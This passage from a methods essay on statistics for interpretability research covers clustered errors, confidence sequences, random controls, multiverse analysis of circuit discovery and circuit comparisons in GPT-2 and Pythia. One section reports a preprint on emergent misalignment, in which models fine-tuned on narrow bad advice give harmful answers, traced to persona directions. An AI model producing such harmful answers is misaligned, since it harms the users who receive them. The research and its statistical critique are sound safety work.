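| Prompts | Templates | Design effect | Effective prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 15 | about 2,000 | 50 |
| 300 | 30 | 3.7 | 81 |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 300 |

Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and 100,000 prompts in their IOI study, as in the second row. All 100,000 prompts count as independent for a claim about those 15 templates, because the templates are then fixed and only the names, places and objects vary. The design effect applies to claims about IOI sentences with other wordings.

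In large groups, even a tiny correlation matters. If the 32,768 features of one SAE had a correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be about 329, and the features would provide as much information as about 100 independent ones.

Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can calculate a clustered standard error without it:

SE = √[Σ d(g)²] / n, summed over all groups g

Here n is the number of observations and d(g) is the sum of the deviations from the overall mean in group g. Suppose there are three templates with two prompts each, and both prompts score 0.9 in the first template, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The mean is 0.6, so when the prompts are grouped by template, the deviations sum to 0.6, 0 and −0.6, and the standard error is √0.72 / 6 = 0.14. Treating each prompt as its own group gives a standard error of 0.10.

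The formula understates the error when there are few groups. A common correction multiplies the estimate by √(G / (G − 1)), where G is the number of groups, which here raises it from 0.14 to 0.17. With 15 templates, a 95% interval should also extend about 2.14 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96.

### Rows and prompts in one study

Some language models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) traces this to a small set of directions in the activations of one 14-billion-parameter model. The preprint is useful here because it reports both the number of rows and the number of distinct prompts in each dataset. The last column below is an upper limit, calculated by assuming that every prompt has the same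 number of rows and that rows from the same prompt are perfectly correlated.

| Dataset | Rows | Distinct prompts | Naive standard error too small by a factor of up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of harmful and harmless answers | 195 | 75 | 1.6 |
| The same, without prompts close to the training topics | 134 | 52 | 1.6 |
| Judged answers, models trained on different numbers of topics | 670 | 52 | 3.6 |
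| Judged answers, removing or adding the directions | 2,100 | 83 | 5.0 |
| Judged answers, first-training-step experiment | 5,200 | 8 | 25 |

Nadaf mostly calculates intervals by resampling prompts, each with all of its rows. For the fine-tuned model, 27.7% of answers were harmful, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the 2,100 answers as independent would have given an interval from about 26% to 30%.

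The unit can also change the score itself. Only when every prompt has the same number of rows does the estimate stay the same, as Nadaf describes, if rows replace prompts as the unit. In this dataset, eight prompts had 50 answers per training run and the other 75 had four, so about 10% of the prompts supplied 57% of the answers. The harmful share is 27.7% when every prompt counts equally and 23.0% when every answer does. For another set of 700 answers, counting answers equally instead of prompts raises the share from 45.4% to 50.4%. These are different estimands, so a paper needs to state which one it reports.

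One of the preprint's conclusions depends on whether rows or prompts are treated as the independent unit. Nadaf tested whether an edit to the model's weights had a selective effect and got an interval from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, which lies inside the range of ±0.4 chosen in advance as negligible. The interval assumes that the 195 rows are independent. If rows from the same prompt were perfectly correlated, it would be 1.6 times as wide, from about −0.48 to 0.28, and would extend beyond the negligible range. Nadaf acknowledges this and keeps only the weaker conclusion that the test found no significant effect.

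Dependence can also make a comparison more precise. Nadaf measured how strongly the first step of fine-tuning pushes the model towards harmful answers, once with insecure code and once with the same code presented as teaching material. Across the 75 prompts, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.99. If both have standard deviation σ and correlation r, their difference has the variance

2σ²(1 − r)

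When two measurements correlate at r = 0.99, the standard deviation of their difference is a tenth of what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The average difference was 1.3 million units, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.9 million. Scores varied between prompts by about 18 million units, so using separate sets of 75 prompts for the two conditions would have given a standard error of about 3 million, too large to detect the difference.

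Resampling prompts can't show how much a result would change if the researcher trained the model again. In a comparison of models trained on one, two or four topics, Nadaf therefore added a separate term for variation between training runs. Nadaf estimated this term from the models with two or three runs, which assumes that the models with only one run would have varied by the same amount.

### Pairs that share a run

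Stability scores are often averages over pairs of runs. Paulo and Belrose's comparison of nine SAEs, for example, has 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because an unusual run affects all eight pairs that include it.

The variance of the average follows from counting the pairs that overlap. With K runs there are P = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The pair of runs 1 and 2 shares run 1 with K − 2 other pairs and run 2 with another K − 2. Let σ² be the variance of one pair's score and ρ the correlation between two pairs with a run in common, and assume that pairs with no run in common are uncorrelated. Then

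variance of the average = (σ² / P) × [1 + 2(K − 2)ρ]

For nine runs, each pair overlaps with 14 others. If ρ is 0.3, the factor in square brackets is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the standard error is about 2.3 times the naive one. The 36 pairs then carry about as much information as seven independent pairs. With 18 runs there are 153 pairs, which carry about as much as 14 independent ones. Doubling the runs roughly doubles the information but more than quadruples the number of pairs. At the same correlation, the naive standard error for Mahale's 28.6 million pairs would be about 67 times too small.

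Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by leaving out one run at a time, a method called the jackknife:

SE = √[((K − 1) / K) × Σ (θ₋ᵢ − θ̄)²], summed over all runs i

Here θ₋ᵢ is the average over the pairs that remain without run i, and θ̄ is the mean of these K averages. Suppose runs A, B and C have a similarity of 0.8 with one another and 0.4 with run D. The average over the six pairs is 0.6. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.09. Leaving out D gives an average of 0.8 and leaving out any other run gives 0.53, so the jackknife standard error is 0.20. The larger standard error is more realistic because all three low similarities come from one unusual run.

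A bootstrap over runs works similarly. The researcher draws nine runs from the nine with replacement, recalculates the average over pairs, and repeats this thousands of times. The same run can appear twice in a draw, and its similarity with itself is 1, so the calculation should leave out pairs that match a run with itself. With nine runs, these make up about one pair in nine, and including them would raise an average of 0.42 to about 0.48.

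### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Error bars can also be too narrow when researchers check their results during an experiment and stop because the results look good. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one check at a sample size chosen in advance. If a researcher checks after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%.

Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) to solve this problem for scores from ablation, patching and similar experiments. CIF uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that have a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously. The researcher can then check as often as necessary and stop at any time. The simplest version has the margin

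√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)], where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here n is the number of draws so far and δ is the total chance of error, such as 0.05. δₙ is the share of δ assigned to sample size n, and the shares add up to δ. After 1,000 draws, the margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single planned check.

Asiaee also uses a narrower version based on betting. For each candidate value c of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against c. After each score Y, the capital is multiplied by

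1 + λ(Y − c)

The stake λ depends only on earlier scores. If c is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every value of c against which the gambler's capital has reached 20. When scores vary little, the capital grows quickly against wrong values, so the interval shrinks faster.

In GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads and found average recoveries between 95.9% and 97.2%. For the 13-head circuit, the betting version established a recovery of at least 90% after 102 draws, while the simpler version took 1,875. The evidence that the circuits recover at least 90% is strong, but the recoveries for 13 heads (97.2%) and three heads (96.4%) are too close to give much reason to prefer either circuit.

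Both versions need scores with fixed limits, because otherwise one extreme score could move the average by any amount. Asiaee therefore clips recovery at 0 and 1, so the guarantee covers only the clipped score.

The margins also require inputs drawn independently from the population in the claim. A hundred prompts from a few templates can support a claim about those templates. For a claim about other wordings, a researcher could average the scores within each template and treat each average as one observation. With 15 templates, the basic margin for a single check would then be 35 points. The betting version could be narrower if the averages were close together.

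A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs wider intervals. Asiaee suggests dividing the allowed chance of error by the number of circuits. For 20 circuits and 1,000 draws each, this raises the margin of error for a single check from 4.3 to 5.8 points.

CIF measures how precisely an experiment estimates a chosen score. Asiaee states that CIF can't establish whether the score captures the right idea of a mechanism or whether the explanation matches the model's causal structure. The GPT-2 small results also cover only that one trained model.

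### One draw of a random control

To show that certain heads matter, researchers often compare the effect of ablating them with the effect of ablating the same number of random heads. The random heads are also a sample, so a single draw can be misleading.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied induction heads. If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. In Pythia 1B, a language model with 128 attention heads, Xu selected 11 heads by their attention to the correct position. Ablating them reduced accuracy on artificial sequences from 4.05% to 0%, while ablating 11 random heads from the same layers raised accuracy to 36.05%.

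Xu then repeated the random control with eight more seeds in three models. The seeds changed which heads were ablated, while each language model stayed the same.

| Model | No ablation | First random draw | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

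Each accuracy was measured on 2,000 sequences. For the first draw in Pythia 1B, where accuracy was 36%, this gives a margin of error of about 2 points. That margin applies only to the 11 heads drawn, and more sequences would have narrowed it without showing how much accuracy varies across other random heads. The eight later draws had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so their average has a standard error of about 2.9 points and isn't clearly different from the 4.05% without ablation.

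Three follow-up experiments failed to explain the 36%. Xu recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed enough when the effect is small. But a small effect in one draw doesn't show that other draws would also have small effects. If the first draw in Pythia 1B had been near 4%, Xu would have stopped there under this rule and missed the wide variation. Xu's main comparison for this model ablates only three heads and relies on a single random draw, with an accuracy of 4.40%.

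The number of random draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. The 11 selected heads gave lower accuracy than all nine random sets. If they were another random set, they would have a one in ten chance of coming lowest. Reaching the usual 5% level would take at least 19 random sets.

### What a null comparison randomises

A control with random heads tests whether any heads from the same layers would have had the same effect, but not whether the method would also find a convincing circuit in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such false positives are a serious problem.

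*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several interpretability methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correcting for the thousands of places it tested, found task-related brain activity. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternative accounts of the model's computation.

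It follows that a null comparison should randomise whatever the explanation credits for the result. Different controls rule out different alternatives:

| What the control randomises | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Which heads the researcher ablates | any heads in those layers would have the same effect |
| Which directions the researcher removes from the activations | any directions would have the same effect |
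| The model's weights | the method finds this structure in untrained networks too |
| Which condition each prompt's scores belong to | the difference between conditions is due to chance |

Nadaf used the second kind of control. Removing the persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. This is good evidence that the particular directions matter. The control doesn't test whether the same method would also find shared directions in an untrained model.

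Comparison with a randomly weighted network is a fairly easy test for an explanation to pass, because an untrained network can't do the task. An explanation that passes could still describe the wrong mechanism. A harder test would compare it with a trained model that does the same task in a different known way, such as one of the compiled models that Miller and colleagues used.

The randomisation also has to keep each dependence unit intact. To test a difference between two conditions, Nadaf randomly flips the sign of each prompt's average difference 10,000 times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. Flipping each row separately would treat rows from the same prompt as independent, which would make large chance differences look rarer than they are and produce false positives.

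### Claims about one model and about models in general

The right independent unit depends on the paper's claim. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts within a model, and the 300 prompts give as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error for a claim about that model's average score is then about 3 points. If average scores also vary between separately trained models, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for a claim about models of this kind, based on that one model, is √(3² + 10²) = 10.4 points.

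Increasing the 300 prompts to 100,000 from the same templates would leave the uncertainty at 10.4. Testing five separately trained models, each with its own 15 templates and 300 prompts, would reduce it to 4.7. The main uncertainty comes from having only one model, so more prompts can't support a claim about models in general.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) frames this problem as one of samples and populations. Each trained model is one instance, defined by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 usually hope to learn something about other models, but they seldom say which population of models they mean or why GPT-2 would represent it.

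Anyone claiming that a finding generalises also has to specify what stays the same. Heads in two models might have the same function, appear at the same point in training, be at a similar depth or connect to similar parts. Trott tested two of these possibilities for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

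The heads appeared at a similar time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their position varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A study of one seed could have reported the time and the layer with equal confidence, but only the time would have generalized well to the other seeds. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the results don't show that the heads have the same effect on the models' predictions.

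In one part of the analysis, Trott correlated the training curves of every pair of models and used linear regression to see which pairs were most alike. This has the same problem as averages over pairs. The 36 models make 630 pairs, and each model appears in 35 of them, so an ordinary regression will tend to understate the standard errors. The main result probably still holds. Curves from models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, against 0.95 for different sizes, and the estimated effect was 25 times its standard error. Resampling whole models would give more reliable standard errors.

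Researchers often can't study this kind of variation because most models come without extra seeds or saved versions from earlier in training. Trott adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories choose which models to build for their own reasons. General claims still need evidence, even when it is hard to get. Researchers can use model families that include several seeds, such as Pythia, or limit their claims to the model they studied. Trott accepts that generalisation is not a concern for someone who only wants to explain one particular model, a goal that may be reasonable for a model that millions of people use.

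Results from extra seeds also generalize only across the factors that vary between training runs. Trott's 36 models differ in size and seed, but they all belong to the Pythia family and learned from the same data. Each model is therefore a separate observation for a claim about Pythia models trained on that data, but all 36 belong to one dependence unit for a claim about language models in general.

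## How the choices combine in one analysis

Most experiments on these choices vary only one choice at a time, but anyone who looks for a circuit has to make all of them. Their effects can add up, cancel out or depend on one another. To measure the combined effect, researchers can use multiverse analysis, in which they run every reasonable combination of choices and report how much the conclusions vary.

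Multiverse analysis comes from psychology. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that the same raw data can produce many data sets for analysis, because researchers decide which data to exclude and how to transform and code the rest. Each combination of decisions can give a different result. Four decisions with three reasonable options each give 3⁴ = 81 data sets, and a paper normally reports only one.

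### Mahale's seven choices

Mahale applied this method to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, in a single-author preprint from August 2026. The study was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts who relied on circuit discovery would file the same statement. Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the analysis plan and success criteria before running the main analyses, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

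| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, which determines how the search scores edges | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Corruption, which determines the altered prompts that supply replacement activations | 4 |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold on that metric | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. Combined with the other choices, these gave 18,480 planned analyses. One discovery objective crashed because of an error in the software library, and Mahale excluded it instead of repairing the code, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

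A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine possible statements that gives the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale also tried a shorter version with only the layers, a longer one that adds the most important part of the prompt, and a separate set written for people affected by a system's decisions.

### The flip rate

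The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(c) × (n(c) − 1) / (N × (N − 1)), summed over all statements c

Here N is the number of analyses and n(c) is the number that lead to statement c. Suppose three of four analyses lead to "early layers, distributed" and one leads to "late layers, sparse". Of the six possible pairs, the three among the first three analyses agree and the three that include the fourth disagree, so the flip rate is 50%. The formula gives the same answer: 1 − (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. The flip rate can therefore be 50% even when 75% of analyses agree on one statement.

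Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, compared with the roughly 89% expected if all nine statements had been equally common. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses that produced a circuit, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Based on the published counts, in about 42% of pairs one analysis points to the early layers and the other to the late layers.

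Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if enough analyses agree on it, and sets the minimum share at 80%. None of the versions reached it. The closest was a version for affected people with only two possible statements, where 72.9% of analyses agreed and the flip rate was 39.5%.

The circuits also had few edges in common. The median pair shared 4% of their combined edges (a Jaccard index of 0.04). Much of this low overlap comes from differences in size. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 10,000, their index can't exceed 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains the whole of the smaller one. Mahale's circuits come in ten sizes from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the counts for each size imply that in 47% of pairs one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other. Those pairs can't exceed 0.04 whatever edges they contain, so the median is weak evidence about whether the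 circuits involve different mechanisms. The upper part of the distribution is more informative, and overlap is low there too, with only a quarter of pairs above about 0.21.

### What standardising each choice removes

To find out which choices matter most, Mahale took each one in turn and compared only analyses in which it was the same.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction in points |
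|---|---|---|
| Metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Corruption | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The metric matters most, but agreeing on a metric would still leave a flip rate of nearly 60%.

The ranking is very different for circuit size. Mahale found that the combination of ablation and corruption explains 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of edges. Ablation alone explains 4.4%, the threshold 4.1% and the metric 0.7%.

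One reason for the difference is that the table holds only one choice fixed at a time. Suppose mean ablation gives small circuits with one kind of corrupted prompt and large circuits with another, while resampling does the reverse. Fixing either the ablation or the corruption alone leaves the same mix of small and large circuits, but fixing both removes the variation. Mahale warns that a standards body that looked at circuit size would standardise the ablation and remove almost none of the instability. That is right if the body standardised only the ablation, but the table doesn't show what would happen if it standardised the corruption too.

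A circuit's size and the statement it leads to can also vary separately. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, so the difference between those sizes adds to the variance in size without changing the statement. Among circuits with exactly 10 edges, 45% of pairs led to different statements.

### Uneven discarding

The metric also determines how many analyses produce a circuit in the first place. Mahale ran 3,960 analyses with each metric:

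| Metric | Produced a circuit | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

It is probably much easier to damage a model by removing a few edges, as comprehensiveness requires, than to reproduce its behaviour with those edges alone, as sufficiency requires.

Comprehensiveness therefore makes up 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%. Suppose 80% of analyses with comprehensiveness lead to "early layers", against 20% with each of the other metrics. If every metric had the same number of analyses, 35% of all analyses would lead to "early layers". In Mahale's mix, 51% would, although no individual result has changed.

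The imbalance affects the table of standardised choices even more, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of analyses. Among pairs that use the same metric, about 77% use comprehensiveness. The remaining flip rate of 59.4% therefore mostly reflects comprehensiveness, and it could be quite different if everyone used sufficiency.

Giving each metric a quarter of the weight, as with frequent and rare features, would correct the mix of metrics. It wouldn't restore the discarded analyses, and the 22% of sufficiency analyses that were kept may not be typical of the rest. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the analyses that found a circuit, but only 19.6% of all 15,840. If "no circuit found" counted as a result, it would be the most common, and the flip rate would be about 67%.

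### The reversal by circuit size

A high flip rate is easier to interpret next to a baseline. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and ran them through the same program. Over all pairs, the flip rate was 0.732 for the discovered circuits and 0.677 for the random ones, so the discovered circuits looked less stable. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 0.275 compared with 0.423 for the random ones.

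| Edges | Analyses | Discovered flip rate | Random flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.338 | 0.662 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.464 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of the model's heads and MLPs, so it always leads to the same statement. Circuits this large make up 45% of the total, and any two random ones agree even if one has 1,000 edges and the other 10,000. This lowers the random flip rate over all pairs, about four fifths of which combine circuits of different sizes. The discovered circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges still lead to several statements, so they don't lower the discovered flip rate in the same way.

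Mahale concludes that discovered circuits are more stable than random ones once the comparison is fair. The table supports this for circuits of up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits are more stable, and above that neither kind varies. The overall figures, 0.275 for discovered circuits and 0.423 for random ones, give equal weight to every pair, so circuits with 10 edges account for 53% of the weight and those with 10,000 edges for another 36%. If each of the ten sizes counted equally, the averages would be 0.386 for discovered circuits and 0.356 for random ones, and the random circuits would again look slightly more stable.

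Circuits of up to 200 edges still give the best test, because large random circuits agree only by including everything. But the reversal depends on how the sizes are weighted, as well as on comparing circuits of equal size. The 0.275 figure includes many pairs of very large circuits, which always agree. Among pairs of equal-sized circuits with at most 2,000 edges each, the flip rate is about 0.45.

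### Are all the combinations defensible?

Mahale took every option from a published implementation, but combining published options doesn't always give an analysis a competent researcher would defend. The accuracy of Mahale's circuits rose from 51% to 95% as they grew. If "correct" means ranking the right name above the wrong one, 51% is about as good as guessing. Circuits with 10 edges account for a third of the statements, and few researchers would present a circuit that can't do the task as an explanation of how the model does it.

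Keeping only the accurate circuits would probably lower the flip rate, but part of the drop would be uninformative. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges contain 15% to 31% of the model's edges, and they agree because they all lead to the same statement. A more useful figure would be the flip rate among circuits that perform the task well and are small enough to explain something.

The study also leaves out some defensible options, such as optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with a value chosen to do as little damage as possible. Adding the missing options could lower the measured flip rate, because the new analyses might mostly lead to the most common statement. The omissions therefore don't make the rate a lower bound, as Mahale argues they do. The study also doesn't show what would happen with another model or task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m but had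 not run it when the preprint appeared.

### Does the rule for statements create the instability?

Any rule that sorts circuits into classes can turn a small difference into a flip. When Mahale moved the boundaries of the size classes to test them, the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. Removing size from the statement lowered the rate to 57.3%, and also restricting the comparison to circuits of equal size lowered it to 27.1%. The size classes therefore contribute to the instability but don't account for all of it.

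The rule for layers is more questionable, because it names only the dominant group. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name are in earlier layers than the heads that copy the answer. Two analyses could each find part of this circuit, one leading to "early layers" and the other to "late layers". Mahale treats these statements as contradictory, but both could be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism. Reporting the share of the circuit in each group of layers would show how often this happens.

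For very large circuits, "early layers" may not describe a location. The published counts imply that 87% of the analyses behind the most common statement found circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges. Large random circuits also all produce a single statement, so the program may give the same statement for any circuit that includes nearly everything.

### Phantom specialisation

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits performed the same computation. Makou and colleagues found evidence of this in their copying task. They named it phantom specialisation, meaning that circuits appear specialised for different inputs but show no corresponding difference in what they do when tested.

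Among their 75 circuits, those for the same band of word frequency overlapped slightly more than those for different bands. In the largest model, the mean Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. A researcher who looked only at overlap might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions (the four bands and their mixture) shared and added the edges that appeared only for one band. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the other conditions:

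transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same band

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models, whereas specialised edges would have a transfer efficiency near zero. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

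To check that the test could detect specialisation, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, against 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%. So the test can detect a clear separation. For the frequency bands, it could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and it can't detect specialisation at particular token positions.

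Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, and matching the bands made almost no difference. The swaps worked best in the later layers, where the model may already have computed its answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model stores the answer the same way for every band than that it computes the answer the same way.

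Results on other tasks give some support. On subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across three bands of matched word length. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also reports that a single task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, and that even a three-edge explanation has no uniquely essential part.

### Mahale's functional test

If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the flip rate would reflect only which of several equivalent circuits each search found. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015. At every circuit size, κ was between 0.016 and 0.047. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

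The low κ is weak evidence for this. Circuits that perform at chance should have a κ near zero because they are guessing, but phantom specialisation concerns circuits that do the task. For accurate circuits, κ depends on whether they make their few mistakes on the same prompts. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and make their mistakes on different prompts. They agree on 90 prompts, all of which both get right, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so κ is about −0.05.

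Makou and colleagues found similarly low κ between circuits that they consider interchangeable. In the four larger models, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, yet κ was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. They attribute this to errors that vary from one search to the next. The lower κ for circuits from the same band is odd, and is another reason not to rely heavily on κ.

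The two studies also searched for circuits differently. Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, while Mahale used EAP and related methods. When Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Mahale's small circuits may therefore disagree because the search didn't find working circuits at those sizes. Running the transfer test on Mahale's accurate circuits would better show whether they are interchangeable.

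Mahale also reports that statements differ more often than the circuits' answers do (73.2% versus 39.7%). With circuit size held fixed, this gap falls below the preregistered minimum of 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the answers differ more often than the statements.

### Keeping the edges that most analyses find

A researcher can combine the circuits instead of reporting how much they vary. *The Parliament in the Model* describes CIRCUS, a method that repeats the search with different attribution methods, examples and thresholds, then keeps the edges that appear in more than half of the results.

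The results from Makou and colleagues suggest that requiring an edge to appear in a majority of conditions is better than requiring it to appear in all of them. In their largest model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the edges found in all five and the full circuit.

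Whether an edge appears in a majority of circuits still depends on which analyses are pooled. In a pool like Mahale's, where 52% of the circuits were chosen using comprehensiveness, an edge could reach a majority without appearing in any circuit chosen with another metric.

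## How to compare two published results

Few readers can repeat two studies in full before comparing their scores. These steps take less work and show whether a ranking is possible:

1. For each paper, write down what varied between analyses, what quantity the score estimates, where the cut-offs lay, which components the score covers and which observations were independent.
2. Sort the differences between the two records by what it would take to remove them.
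3. Where data or code allow, recalculate both scores with the same settings. Otherwise, report the range of scores that reasonable settings produce, or decline to rank the results.
4. Put an interval on the difference between the scores.

Step 2 is to ask whether each difference would still matter with unlimited data. If one paper used 500 prompts and the other used 5,000 from the same templates, that difference wouldn't matter, because it affects only precision. Reanalysis can remove some of the differences that would. For example, if the papers used cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9, someone can apply the same cut-off to both sets of similarities. Any difference that remains means the papers measured different quantities, as when one team retrained the model and the other only resampled prompts.

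For step 4, if the two studies are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

(θ₁ − θ₂) ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the scores and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. Checking whether the separate intervals overlap is not enough. Scores of 70% and 63%, each with a margin of 4 points, have overlapping intervals (66% to 74% and 59% to 67%). But the difference is 7 points with a margin of 5.7, which excludes zero. If both studies used the same prompts or training runs, it is better to calculate the difference for each prompt or run and then average.

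### The record for two circuits

The IOI and greater-than circuits both come from GPT-2 small and have almost the same published scores. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Their metric, the probability difference, is the total probability of later years minus that of the start year and earlier years. It averaged 81.7% for the full model and 72.7% for the circuit. They report that the circuit achieves 89.5% of the original performance, but 72.7 / 81.7 is 89.0%, and rounding can't explain the difference.

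To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues paired each sentence with a copy whose start year ends in 01, such as 1701. They passed the original sentence's signals through the circuit and the copy's signals through the rest of the model. The copy's signals raise the probability of any year after 01, so they push the model towards wrong answers. When the researchers did the reverse, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

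| | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| What varied between analyses | nothing (one circuit, found by hand) | nothing (one circuit, found by hand) |
| Metric | logit difference, circuit's average divided by model's | probability difference, circuit's average divided by model's |
| Replacement activations | mean over prompts with three unrelated names | the same sentence with a start year ending in 01 |
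| Cut-off for including a component | judged from its effect, except for backup heads (the top eight) | judged from its effect |
| Components in the circuit | 26 heads | 7 heads and 4 MLPs |
| Left intact in the test | all MLPs | everything that feeds into the 7 heads |
| Prompts | 15 templates, 100,000 prompts | 1 template, 10,000 prompts |
| Trained models | 1 | 1 |

The number of prompts affects only precision. The metric, the replacement activations and the parts left intact all change the estimand, but both teams released their code, so a reanalysis could use the same settings for both circuits. The tasks would still differ, so even then the scores could show only how fully each circuit accounts for its own task.

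Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the two kinds of replacement also differ in how much information they keep about the prompt being tested. The greater-than replacement depends on the sentence being tested, so it can carry useful information about it, in this case the noun and the century. The IOI replacement is an average over many prompts, which removes most of what is particular to one prompt.

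### Matching the ablations

Other researchers have scored both circuits again, which allows some closer comparisons without new experiments.

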